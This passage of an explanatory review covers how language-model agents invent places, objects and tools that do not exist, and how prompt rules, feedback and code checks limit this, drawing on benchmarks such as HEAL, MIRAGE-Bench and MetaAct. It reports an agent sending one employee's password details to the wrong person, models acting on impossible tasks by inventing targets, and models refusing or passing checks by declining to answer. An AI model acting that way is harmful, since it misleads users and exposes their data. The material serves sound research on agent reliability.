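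Memory is a more plausible cause, because agreements that residents of the consumer town make in conversation carry over into their later plans. Chu and colleagues describe a plan that David made with his wife Lisa to have breakfast at the coffee shop, a real location in the town. Lisa then invited Sophie, Rebecca, Alex and Maria in separate conversations. If David had proposed an invented café instead, all six residents could have had its name in their memories by the end of the morning. Each resident's next prompt might then contain both the official list, which omits the café, and a memory of agreeing to meet there.

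How a model would resolve that contradiction is unknown, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that agents with very long inputs may rely too heavily on the most recent text, which would favor whichever of the two came last. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to name the latest value of each item after reading a series of updates, and their accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated. This suggests an invented name could become harder to ignore as more memories mention it.

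On the other hand, Eliav asked models to confirm false statements about the made-up reference book, such as a wrong diameter for a star. The models agreed in at most 8.3% of cases under any condition, and usually in 3% or fewer. Models can evidently resist a false statement when a question draws attention to it, but a planning prompt that mentions a café in passing doesn't draw attention to whether the café exists.

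### How far better models reduce the risk

Newer models follow some kinds of rules far more reliably. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated a 2025 test in which a model has to write a business report containing a given list of words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that models from 2025 began to miss words when the list reached around 200 to 300 words, and missed up to half of them when it reached 500. Several newer models included all 500, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of a list of 5,000.

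GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's test, but with seven rules, it satisfied all of them less than half the time. The two results are compatible because Arize's rules all require the same simple thing, while Vasileva's mix word counts, formats and puzzles. Arize's test also would not catch a mistake like the town's bistro, which is an addition to the list. A report passes if it contains all 500 required words, whatever else is in it.

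Eliav's results are better evidence for the optimistic view because they include a count of inventions. When asked for a fact that the reference book didn't contain, the five models never made one up in 5,760 attempts. But the models increasingly refused to answer other kinds of questions as the text neared the limit of what they could handle, so part of this record may reflect caution rather than successful searching. Refusing was also an acceptable answer in that test, whereas a simulated resident still needs a plan for dinner.

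For many uses the remaining risk may be negligible. A researcher who wants to know whether a discount attracts customers can probably tolerate one failed dinner among 231 meals. The risk matters more in a simulation of a large city, or in a study of rare events, where a few false ones could change the result. The risk also depends on which model the builder can afford to run thousands of times. When given only ten rules, the smaller of Eliav's two open Qwen models followed all of them in 59% of its essays, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 5.

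A builder can estimate the error rate for a particular town by counting invented entities. If the model makes about 3,000 independent choices (four simulated weeks at 770 choices a week) without inventing anything, the builder can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Even 5,760 independent choices without an invented entity would only lower that 95% limit to about 0.05%. At that rate, the consumer town would have a one-in-three chance of at least one invented entity in a week.

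## Experiments that remove or contradict what a task needs

Measuring a low error rate in ordinary runs takes thousands of choices. Researchers can study the errors in fewer runs by provoking them, for example by telling a household agent to turn on a washing machine in a home that doesn't have one.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (June 2025) gave 2,574 prompts of this kind to 12 language models from 2024 and early 2025. They made the prompts by altering the household benchmark of Li and colleagues, which runs on two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

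### Four ways to alter a household task

Each prompt in the benchmark describes a task and lists the objects in the home, with each object's current state and the states it can have. The model has to turn the task into goals that a planning program can read. A goal can specify an object's state (the washing machine is on) or relate two objects (the soap is inside the washing machine). In an example from *Goal Interpretation*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, the task is to clean some trays, a bowl and a refrigerator with a rag. The model has to match each item named in the task to a numbered object, such as refrigerator 97.

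Chakraborty and colleagues define a hallucination as content that the scene doesn't support, meaning any object that isn't in the scene or any state that isn't allowed. One model, for instance, wrote that a chair should be "ARRANGED", although the chair could only be clean, free, grabbed or occupied.

Some of the altered prompts add a distractor, an irrelevant object that the home doesn't contain. One task was to place books on a shelf, and the altered version added "Be sure not to bump into the printer." The home had no printer, but a model wrote a goal that the agent must not touch it. This counts as a hallucination, though a fairly harmless one, since the agent can't violate that goal.

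Other prompts keep the task but remove an object it needs. When the task was to put books into a carton and the list contained no books, a model wrote goals for two numbered books, apparently because the task used the plural.

A third group of prompts gives the objects new names, with "detergent" for soap and "pail" for bucket. One model put the detergent in the "pail" but placed the "bucket" next to the sink, using both names for one object.

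The most drastic change replaces the whole object list with one from an unrelated scene. A model was told to place a book on a shelf in a scene with only a scanner, a table and a floor, and it still wrote a goal that put a book on a shelf. Chakraborty and colleagues treat an empty plan or a refusal as the correct answer for these contradictory scenes and for prompts with a needed object removed. The original task is still possible when the change only adds a distractor or a new name.

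### Two ways to count inventions

Chakraborty and colleagues use two measures that other researchers designed for checking image captions. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the share of the objects named in the answers that don't exist in the scene:

CHAIR = invented objects named / all objects named

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) starts from a list of absent objects, such as the removed washing machine, and asks of each one whether the answer mentions it:

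POPE = absent objects that the answer mentions / absent objects asked about

Suppose the task needs soap and a washing machine, and the scene has neither. An answer that names both, and a plate that is in the scene, has a CHAIR score of 2/3, or 67%. If the answer names seven more real objects, CHAIR falls to 20%, although the model has invented the same two objects. POPE is 100% in both cases. But POPE only covers the objects on its list, so it would not count an invented dryer that isn't listed.

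### What the models invented

The table gives object hallucination rates in VirtualHome for five of the models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested in 2025. In "Thinking" mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Unmodified prompt (CHAIR) | Contradictory scene (CHAIR) | Contradictory scene (POPE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 37.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
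| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5% | 36.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 18.4% | 47.1% |

Larger models were better at ignoring distractors. When the task contained one, 25.6% of the objects Llama-3-8B named were invented, compared with 12.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.9% for GPT-4o. Size made much less difference in the contradictory scenes, where the rate was 38.5% for Llama-3-8B and about the same for the other two.

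Thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash when the task was still possible. Its rate with renamed objects was 5.7% with thinking and 12.7% without. Thinking made the model worse when the scene lacked something the task needed, both in the contradictory scenes and when a single object was removed (22.4% with thinking, 14.4% without). Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to justify including the missing object. Chakraborty and colleagues quote reasoning from two small models based on DeepSeek-R1 that fits this explanation. One model wrote that the washing machine wasn't listed, then included it on the grounds that the task implied it.

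Renaming objects caused the fewest errors overall, but not for every model. In VirtualHome, 31.0% of the objects that Claude 3.5 Sonnet referred to after the renaming were absent from the new list, about twice its rate in contradictory scenes. GPT-4o's rate was 22.6%. Both models probably used more familiar names for the right objects. A program with a list of common synonyms could repair many of these errors.

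Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where the models in the table's first four rows named no absent objects under unmodified prompts. BEHAVIOR's task descriptions state almost exactly which object should go where, whereas a VirtualHome task may just be to write an email, and the model has to infer that this takes a computer and a keyboard. Contradictory scenes still caused many errors in BEHAVIOR for some models, including GPT-4o (31.9%), but none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

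### From provoked errors to ordinary runs

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their changes to the prompts raised hallucination rates by a factor of up to 40. That factor is large partly because the rates under unmodified prompts were so low. With unmodified prompts, which are the better guide to an ordinary run, the larger models invented at most about 2% of the objects they named. In October 2024, Li and colleagues published tests of then-current models on a related planning task, in which invented objects or actions spoiled 0% to 6.2% of plans in VirtualHome and 0% to 11% in BEHAVIOR.

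The rates from these experiments do apply to moments in an ordinary run when a resident wants something the town lacks. To illustrate with made-up percentages, if 1% of the consumer town's 770 weekly choices were like this and the model invented a name in 40% of them, the result would be about three invented names a week. No builder has counted how often such moments occur.

The experiment also tests a somewhat different error from the bistro example. Many of the tasks name the missing object, so the model mostly repeats a word from the request instead of inventing a place. This is closer to the case of a resident whose memory mentions an invented café that is not on the official list. The results suggest that the model would often follow the memory, although a direct instruction probably has more influence than a friend's remembered remark.

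HEAL is weaker evidence about prompt constraints. Every prompt listed the objects in the scene, so the results show that listing objects often fails to keep a model to them. But Chakraborty and colleagues don't discuss whether the prompts also told the models to use only those objects, and they didn't compare prompts with and without such a rule. At least one of the small DeepSeek-based models treated the list as binding at first, reasoning that the TV wasn't listed, "so I can't include it", but then included it.

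The study examines goals but doesn't have agents act on them. Li and colleagues' earlier results give some idea of how goals affect planning. In BEHAVIOR, when Cohere's Command R planned from its own reading of the task instead of from correct goals, the share of plans that failed because of an invented object or action rose from 13% to 38%. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 1% to 3%.

### Telling the model what it got wrong

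Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to correct three of the smaller models by prompting them again after a mistake. For general feedback, they told the model, "Your previous response is inconsistent with the scene information", and asked it to refine its answer. For specific feedback, they named the objects that the scene didn't contain. The table gives the POPE rates for contradictory scenes in VirtualHome.

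| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Feedback naming the objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Naming the absent objects helped much more, but the models still mentioned many of them. Naming worked far better on distractors, where Qwen-14B's rate fell from 72.7% to 0.3% and Llama-3-8B's fell to zero. A model can drop a distractor and still complete the task, but in a contradictory scene it would have to abandon the task because nothing is left to do.

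By the CHAIR measure, general and specific feedback worked about equally well in contradictory scenes. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 52.6% to 38.8% with general feedback and 38.2% with specific. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain why the measures disagree. The models may have replaced the objects named in the feedback with other invented ones, which CHAIR counts but POPE doesn't. They may also have named fewer real objects.

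An entity check could produce the specific feedback automatically, since it identifies which names failed. These results come from small models that received one round of correction, and larger models may respond better. Li and colleagues let GPT-4o retry failed plans up to three times, with an error message before each retry. The share of plans with a missing step fell from 25.3% to 14.1%, but the share with an invented object or action stayed at 1.3%.

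Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether a picture of the scene helps with distractors. Three small models that accept images mentioned 30% to 41% of the absent objects when given only the text, and 24% to 36% when also given a picture.

### A shower in place of a washing machine

A plan can contain no invented objects and still be wrong. When the task was to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, one of the stronger models set the goal of turning on the shower. In another case, a model correctly stated that there was no cat to pick up, then told the agent to pick up some clothes instead. When the task was to wax the dust off a vehicle, a model chose to clean the bed and the door.

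An entity check would accept all three plans, because the shower, the clothes, the bed and the door are all in the scene. CHAIR and POPE also score them as free of hallucination. To find out how common such plans were, Chakraborty and colleagues took the answers without hallucinations from five larger models and separated refusals and empty plans from plans for the wrong thing. In contradictory VirtualHome scenes, refusals and empty plans made up 73.7% of these answers for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.

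When only one needed object was missing, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or left the plan empty in 20.0% of answers, and the other four models did so in fewer than 10%. These low rates may overstate the problem, because the study treats any plan as a failure. If a laundry task lacks only the soap, a person might reasonably load the machine anyway.

Builders of simulated towns often want residents to accept substitutes, but whether a substitute is acceptable depends on what the original choice was for. A resident who can't find a bistro and eats at the Local Diner has behaved sensibly, and the simulation records the sale. But a resident who can't buy a smoothie and has only a coffee for breakfast may run low on energy.

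### Freezing an agent before a risky step

Household tasks test one decision at the start of a plan, but an agent can also lose track of what it has done after working for a while. MIRAGE-Bench, the July 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests agents at such points in tasks that use websites, office software and coding tools. It classifies hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the agent's past actions, or the current state of the environment.

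One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a manager named Sarah for permission to take some code offline. When Sarah asked how long it would be unavailable, the agent replied "1-2 weeks". This counts as contradicting the instructions because nothing in them supported any estimate. An agent can also contradict its history by repeating a step it has already completed, or contradict the environment by clicking a button missing from the page.

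A more serious case involved two employees with invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's password information to Mike. Checking that the people and the chat exist would not catch this error, because they all do. A program would have to compare the intended recipient with the open chat.

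Such errors are hard to study because a second run of the same task may take a different path. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents on existing benchmarks, searched the records for risky moments, and saved everything the model had received just before the decision. They could then give any model the same saved input and ask only for its next action. They also used OpenAI's o4-mini to write variations, such as new questions from a colleague that the agent could not answer.

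There is often no single correct action, so o4-mini also acted as the judge. It read the tested model's reasoning and action and classified them as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. Continuing to look for a missing button without inventing it or reporting the problem counts as incomplete. The judge agreed with human ratings in 75.6% of a sample of 160 cases.

Among the models that could process every situation, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o's rate was 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 30.8%. The judge disagrees with people in about a quarter of cases, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The differences between kinds of situation were larger. When the user wanted something the environment made impossible, GPT-4o hallucinated 59.3% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.7%. Irrelevant pop-ups caused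 almost no hallucinations in most models.

These situations came from agents at work, which makes them more natural than HEAL's swapped object lists. They were still selected as risky moments, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of an agent's actions are hallucinated. Freezing the situation also hides what would have happened next. An agent that searches for an answer might find none and say so.

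### Tests of newer models

VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR are still in use, for example in the *Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, whose measures include hallucination rates. Two studies from May 2026 tested newer models on other impossible tasks, and many of the models tried them anyway.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gave models photographs of real rooms and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. Of these, 1,250 mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, such as a rubber duck. The right response was to decline or ask for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 75.2% of the missing objects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 59.4%, the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 for 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 for 10.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the oldest of the four, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this.

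Yeke and colleagues had another model classify GPT-5.4's failures on all the instructions. In 430 cases, GPT-5.4 had invented a specific target, for example a red card beside a box, and described how it would pick the card up. More often, it chose one of several possible objects without asking which one the user meant.

A photograph is harder to check than a list of names, because a model can misread it and an object outside the picture may still be in the room. The standard prompt also included an instruction to describe how the robot would complete the task, with no mention of abstaining. Both are reasons to expect fewer errors in a town where the prompt lists every location.

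Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed tools instead of objects. A tool is a function an agent can call, such as one that makes a payment. They had three strong models solve ordinary tasks, identified the tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers judged over 94% of a sample of 283 to be impossible. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to decide first whether the task was possible and to stop if it wasn't.

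GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. A model that continues may just be trying the remaining tools without inventing anything. But according to Lin and colleagues, an agent that assumes a task is solvable when no suitable tool is available may call an irrelevant tool or make one up.

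The studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. When objects were missing, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained 12.7% of the time without reasoning and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting, in line with HEAL's result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tested models with no tools or only irrelevant ones, also reports that stronger reasoning increased tool hallucination. But Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning consistently made models better at recognizing impossible tasks. The prompts may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was possible, so the models could use their reasoning to decide that. The robot models had to say how they would complete the task, and could use extra reasoning to find a way around the problem.

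Yeke and colleagues also tested a written rule on 1,000 of their instructions. The rule, added to the prompt, stated that abstaining was a valid response and listed when to do it, including when a requested object isn't visible. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Adding worked examples to the rule raised the rates to 88.6% and 93.6%. A rule in the prompt can therefore prevent most, but not all, of these errors in recent models.

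The passage both stated the rule and gave the model an acceptable alternative to acting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The consumer town's prompt has a rule but no such alternative. All 1,000 instructions called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many tasks the same rule would make a model refuse when it could have done them, and in a simulated town each such refusal could make an agent miss a meal.

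## Written rules compared with checks in code

Even the most effective written rules in Yeke and colleagues' experiment failed to prevent 6% to 11% of the errors. An entity check, which Chu and colleagues suggest for the consumer town, works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

### Looking up a name

The code extracts the name from the model's answer, normalizes it and looks it up on the town's map. If the lookup fails, the code follows a repair policy. Extraction is easy in the consumer town because the name is in the JSON field "target". To remove differences that don't matter, the code might then convert the name to lower case, strip accents and drop a leading "the", so that "the coffee shop" and "The Coffee Shop" become the same string.

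The dinner plan becomes "new bistro near oak view condos", and what happens to it depends on how the code compares strings.

Exact matching finds no such place and correctly rejects the plan. But it also rejects "Local Café", which may be another name for The Coffee Shop. If so, the resident misses a meal because the plan used a different name, and a builder who counts every rejection as an invented place will overstate how often the model invents places.

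Substring matching accepts a target that contains a name from the map, which helps with answers like "the Local Diner on Main Street". But if Oak View Condos is on the map as one of the town's homes, the bistro plan contains its full name, so the code would send the resident to the condos for dinner.

Similarity matching picks the closest name on the map. If the code measures closeness by spelling, it can choose the wrong place. Turning "local cafe" into "local diner" takes four single-letter edits, while turning it into "coffee shop" takes at least eight, so two friends who agreed to have coffee would end up at the diner. Comparing meanings would probably handle the café better, but it might replace the bistro with the Local Diner, which is a sensible place for dinner but not the one the model chose.

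| Method | "the coffee shop" | "Local Café" | "new bistro near Oak View Condos" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, without normalizing | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Exact, after normalizing | The Coffee Shop | Rejected | Rejected |
| Substring, after normalizing | The Coffee Shop | Rejected | Oak View Condos, if on the map |
| Closest spelling | The Coffee Shop | Local Diner | Oak View Condos, if on the map |
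| Closest meaning | The Coffee Shop | Probably The Coffee Shop | Possibly Local Diner |

A builder can avoid most of these mistakes by normalizing names and then matching them exactly, with a short list of aliases that maps "Local Café" to The Coffee Shop. Someone has to write the aliases, but a town with ten locations needs few, and the log of rejected names shows which are missing.

### What to do with a name that fails

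Rejecting or dropping the action is the simplest policy, but in the consumer town the resident misses a meal and a shop may lose a sale. Replacing the name lets the resident eat, but the program has then made a choice that is attributed to the resident in the study, which can bias the results. Adding the bistro to the world keeps the model's choice, but two runs of the same experiment may then have different towns.

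Retrying leaves the choice with the model but requires another call. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026), a system that infers what a person operating a robot wants to do, uses this policy. Its code accepts a language model's choice only if it belongs to the current set of valid candidates. Otherwise the model tries again with the validation error in its prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the system has no choice to act on, so a simulated town that used this policy would still need a fallback.

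Results also depend on how strictly a program responds to repeated errors. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on tasks that required them to call tools in a prescribed way. In one setting, the code blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. This raised five models' scores for following the procedure and slightly lowered the other two. In a stricter setting, the code ended the run after three violations of the same rule, so the model had no further chance to recover, and four of the seven models did worse than in any other setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with warnings and 0.530 in the stricter setting.

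Letting a repeated call through would make no sense when the restaurant is invented, because the environment can't carry out the action. But the result does support giving a resident another chance rather than ending the day or the whole experiment.

### Entity checks in coding agents

No builder of a simulated town has reported testing an entity check, so the most direct evidence comes from agents that write software. These agents' environment is a collection of files, and they sometimes refer to a file or function that doesn't exist.

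In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 records of coding agents and found that 7.9% of 120,801 tool calls relied on a false assumption about the environment. Most of the records were of failed runs, so this rate isn't typical. Missing files and wrong paths made up 43% of these errors, and missing modules or undefined names another 42%. After a bad call, agents that recovered needed a median of three extra steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases the researchers traced, the agent never successfully retried the intended action.

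The program checks each action before it runs. It puts the action into a standard form, extracts the conditions the action depends on (for example, that a module exists and contains a certain function), checks them against the files and reports any that fail. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the action through, which limits false alarms but misses some errors. In a test on 2,508 actions labeled by experts, 94% of the actions it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 0.817, which implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty actions. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens.

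When the program reported what was missing, agents corrected 95.0% of the bad calls in a controlled test and 97.8% in live runs. Across 79 tasks, the checks cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. In HEAL, by contrast, small models often kept naming an object after feedback had identified it as absent.

The difference may come from the alternatives available to the agents. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, the agent asks for "env" when the module contains "Env", so it can easily find the right name from the error message. This is similar to a resident writing "Local Café" for The Coffee Shop. But the map has no equivalent for a new bistro, so a resident who wants one must change the plan.

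If the consumer town's model invented a name in 1% of its 770 weekly choices, the check would catch about eight. Retrying each one once would leave about 0.4 invented names a week if retries succeeded 95% of the time, and about four if they succeeded half the time. In either case, the check would identify the ones that remained.

### Mapping free text to the nearest action

The first household agents that ran on large language models already replaced faulty steps with similar valid ones. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, write plans for 88 tasks in VirtualHome, the household simulator that HEAL later used. The models wrote in ordinary English and received no description of the home, so most of their plans could not run.

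The researchers listed all 47,522 action steps that the simulator allowed. A smaller language model turned each of them, and each step the planner wrote, into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. The code then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

C(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At each point in the plan, the planner proposed several possible steps. The code scored the valid actions by their similarity to a proposal, adding a bonus for proposals to which the planner assigned a high probability. It added the highest-scoring action to the prompt, so the planner wrote its next step after a valid action instead of its own wording. If the best score was below a threshold, the plan ended.

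| Model | Executable plans, before and after | Plans people judged correct, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.1% → 78.6% | 64.9% → 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.8% → 73.1% | 77.9% → 66.1% |

The mapping made many more plans executable, but people judged fewer of them to be correct. Huang and colleagues traced the drop in correctness to two main problems. The code was poor at mapping steps that combined several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Some plans also ended too early, in part because the simulator had no action close enough to what the task required.

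The same trade-off applies to the threshold in a simulated town. A low threshold sends a resident who planned to eat at the bistro to the diner instead, while a high one leaves the resident without dinner. These figures combine wrong names, wrong formats and missing steps in models that are now very old, so they don't show how often a modern name matcher would pick the wrong place. They do show why the share of actions that run is a poor measure of a repair policy, since a policy that sent every resident to the Local Diner for every meal would score 100%.

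### The same rules as text and as guards

For rules about the order and repetition of actions, *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a check in code with the same rule written in the prompt. None of the tests above made this comparison.

The researchers used two text environments. In ScienceWorld, agents carry out school science experiments. Some tasks require the agent to "focus on" the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the episode immediately. In WebShop, agents have at most 15 steps to search a simulated online store for a product. The researchers compared two versions with the same language model (DeepSeek-V4-flash), test tasks, number of steps and evidence from earlier failures. In one version, the lessons from those failures went into the prompt as text, while in the other, code turned them into guards that blocked any action that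 broke a rule.

| Episodes with at least one violation | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The guards raised the average task score by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. The text rule lowered the ScienceWorld score by 0.15 points, and neither of the two text versions in WebShop produced a clear gain.

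The researchers counted violations with the same guard that had blocked them, so the drop to 0% is less impressive than it looks. Two other results are more informative. Stating the rule correctly in the prompt made almost no difference to violations, and the agents did better at their tasks when code enforced the rule. Zhao and colleagues use the term "knowing-doing gap" to mean that an agent may not follow a rule in its prompt when it chooses an action.

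Repeating the rule did not always make agents comply. When a guard blocked an action, the agent's next prompt included the exact rule, and the agent had two more attempts. Agents complied within those attempts 88.1% of the time in WebShop but only 35.1% of the time in ScienceWorld.

A separate experiment with GPT-4.1-mini in ScienceWorld compared masking, which removes forbidden actions from the available options, with messages that explain the rule. The messages alone raised the score by 5.65 points but didn't stop all violations. Masking stopped them all, and combining the two raised the score by 8.63 points, more than either did alone. The explanation helps the agent find a better option when one is removed. This suggests that the code for the consumer town should block the bistro and tell the model that no such place exists, perhaps with a list of the places that do.

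Applying these results to invented places is an inference, because the guards mainly controlled when an agent could take an action and whether it could repeat that action. The environments also define which actions are available at each step, so their agents had less room to invent something. A written rule may work better for names than for the order of actions, because an agent must keep track of what it has already done to follow an order. But the case for code is also stronger for names, because comparing a string with a list is simpler than checking a sequence of actions.

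A second study also found that agents perform better when code enforces the rules. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models were due to illegal moves. They had the same model write a program that checks whether a move is legal, and improve it using feedback from the game. During play, the program rejected illegal moves and prompted the model again with a warning. In tests on 145 text games, every move the program accepted was legal. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

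Lou and colleagues removed the lists of available moves from some games' prompts, so the checker's rules had to be learned from feedback. The chess checker took 64 rounds of revision. A simulated town's entity check doesn't require this learning, because the code can look entities up on the map. Lou and colleagues also left out nine games in which players act through free dialogue, where a program can't easily define a legal move. Checks in a simulated town have the same limit, since code can check where two residents agree to meet but not everything they talk about.

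### How guards go wrong

A mistaken guard blocks correct actions every time, while a mistaken sentence in a prompt may have little effect. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write guard rules from records of earlier runs. In their first attempt for WebShop, the model saw only failed runs. The resulting guard would have blocked at least one action in 61.4% of the successful runs, because successful agents did some of the same things as unsuccessful ones.

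They then included successful runs and tested each guard on old records before using it. To pass, a guard had to block something in at least 30% of the failed runs, while blocking no more than 15% of the actions that had changed what the agent observed and no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs. On new records, guards that passed blocked useful actions less often than guards that failed (6.5% against 23.1%). A builder could test an entity check the same way, by running it over old plans and seeing which real places it rejects.

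Two other guard systems did badly in ALFWorld and WebShop in the same comparison. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a payment above a certain amount. OntoGuard checks actions against relationships learned from demonstrations. In ALFWorld, another text environment, a basic agent solved 79.9% of household tasks with no guard, 33.6% with *AgentSpec* and 29.9% with OntoGuard. In WebShop, its success rate fell from 18% with no guard to 0% with *AgentSpec* and 4% with OntoGuard. OntoGuard did help in a crafting game, where success rose from 61.7% to 78.3%. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests to promote their own system, and *AgentSpec* was designed to prevent unsafe actions rather than to finish tasks. Still, the results show that adding a guard can make an agent much worse at its tasks.

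A guard also enforces only the rules it can express. Zhao and colleagues' system has six rule templates, such as "do this before that" and "don't repeat an action that changed nothing". It produced usable guards for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Most of the rejected candidates blocked nothing in the failed runs, often because the model had described a problem in words but chosen a rule that didn't detect it. An entity check is limited in the same way, because it checks only names.

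Guards can interfere with one another as they accumulate. When Zhao and colleagues combined many guards that had each passed the tests, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 45%, and to 51% when the guards covered overlapping situations. With overlapping guards, more than a third of the episodes had over half their actions blocked. In a simulated town, checks on opening hours, budgets, menus and travel times could similarly combine to leave a hungry resident with no permitted way to eat.

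Running a guard takes very little computation, but the retries it causes can use many tokens. Agents with guards used about 85,000 tokens per episode in ScienceWorld, compared with 22,000 for the basic agent. Part of the increase came from guarded agents lasting longer, since agents without guards often made an early mistake that ended the episode.

### Better text before the check

Better text can reduce the errors that a check has to catch. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had teams of three agents find and defuse five simulated bombs in five connected rooms. Each agent saw only its own room and could message the others. The prompt specified which rooms were connected and which wire cutters each agent had.

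GPT-4 agents still tried to walk between unconnected rooms and use cutters they didn't have, and they sometimes referred to bombs that didn't exist. Li and colleagues then told the agents to keep a written belief state, a short summary of the rooms, bombs and tools, and to update it after each observation. The summary stayed in the prompt even when older messages no longer fit.

Invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9% of all actions, and the teams finished in an average of 12.3 rounds instead of 28.3. Each condition had only three trials, and the model dates from March 2023, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The percentages include every kind of invalid action, and few of those the paper describes involved an invented object.

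This result is compatible with the finding that text made no difference in ScienceWorld, because the text there added a rule, while the belief state kept the agent's information about its situation up to date. If an agent has lost track of which bombs its team has defused, a record of them is more useful to it than another instruction.

The program rejected impossible actions both with and without the belief state, and returned messages such as "There is no bomb in the current location". Even with the belief state, about one action in seven was invalid and needed this check. The model also writes the belief state itself, so a false belief could persist there. In a simulated town, the code could fill in the agent's location, money and nearby shops, and leave only plans and opinions to the model.

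### Checking where a name came from

An entity check tests only whether a place exists, so it misses cases where an agent names a real place it has no way of knowing about. Catching these cases requires a record of what the agent has seen.

Elkoussy and Perez developed a language for writing such rules about an agent's whole history. One of their rules requires every name in the final answer to have appeared earlier in the output of a tool:

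for every e in ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

Here a is the answer, ent(a) is the set of file names, identifiers and numbers that the code extracts from a, τ is the record of the run, and out(τ) is the set of all such items in the tool outputs.

The test of the rule used 160 questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 public software projects. Three models could open the files but often answered from memory instead. Under the default prompt, 49.7% of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B were correct but contained names that no tool had returned. A check that the function or class exists would accept such an answer, because it is at the location given.

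Under a stricter prompt, the models had to answer only from what they had retrieved, or refuse. More answers then satisfied the rule, but mostly because the models refused, and a refusal passes automatically because it contains no names. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that were correct and fully supported rose from 0% to 3.4%, while the share that satisfied the rule without being correct rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. In a simulated town, a resident who stays home all day would also pass an entity check, so a builder should count missed meals as well.

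The rule is also easy to satisfy by accident, because a name can appear in a tool's output without supporting the model's claim about it. The code accepted 20.9% of the answers, while a language model that read the full records accepted 6.4%.

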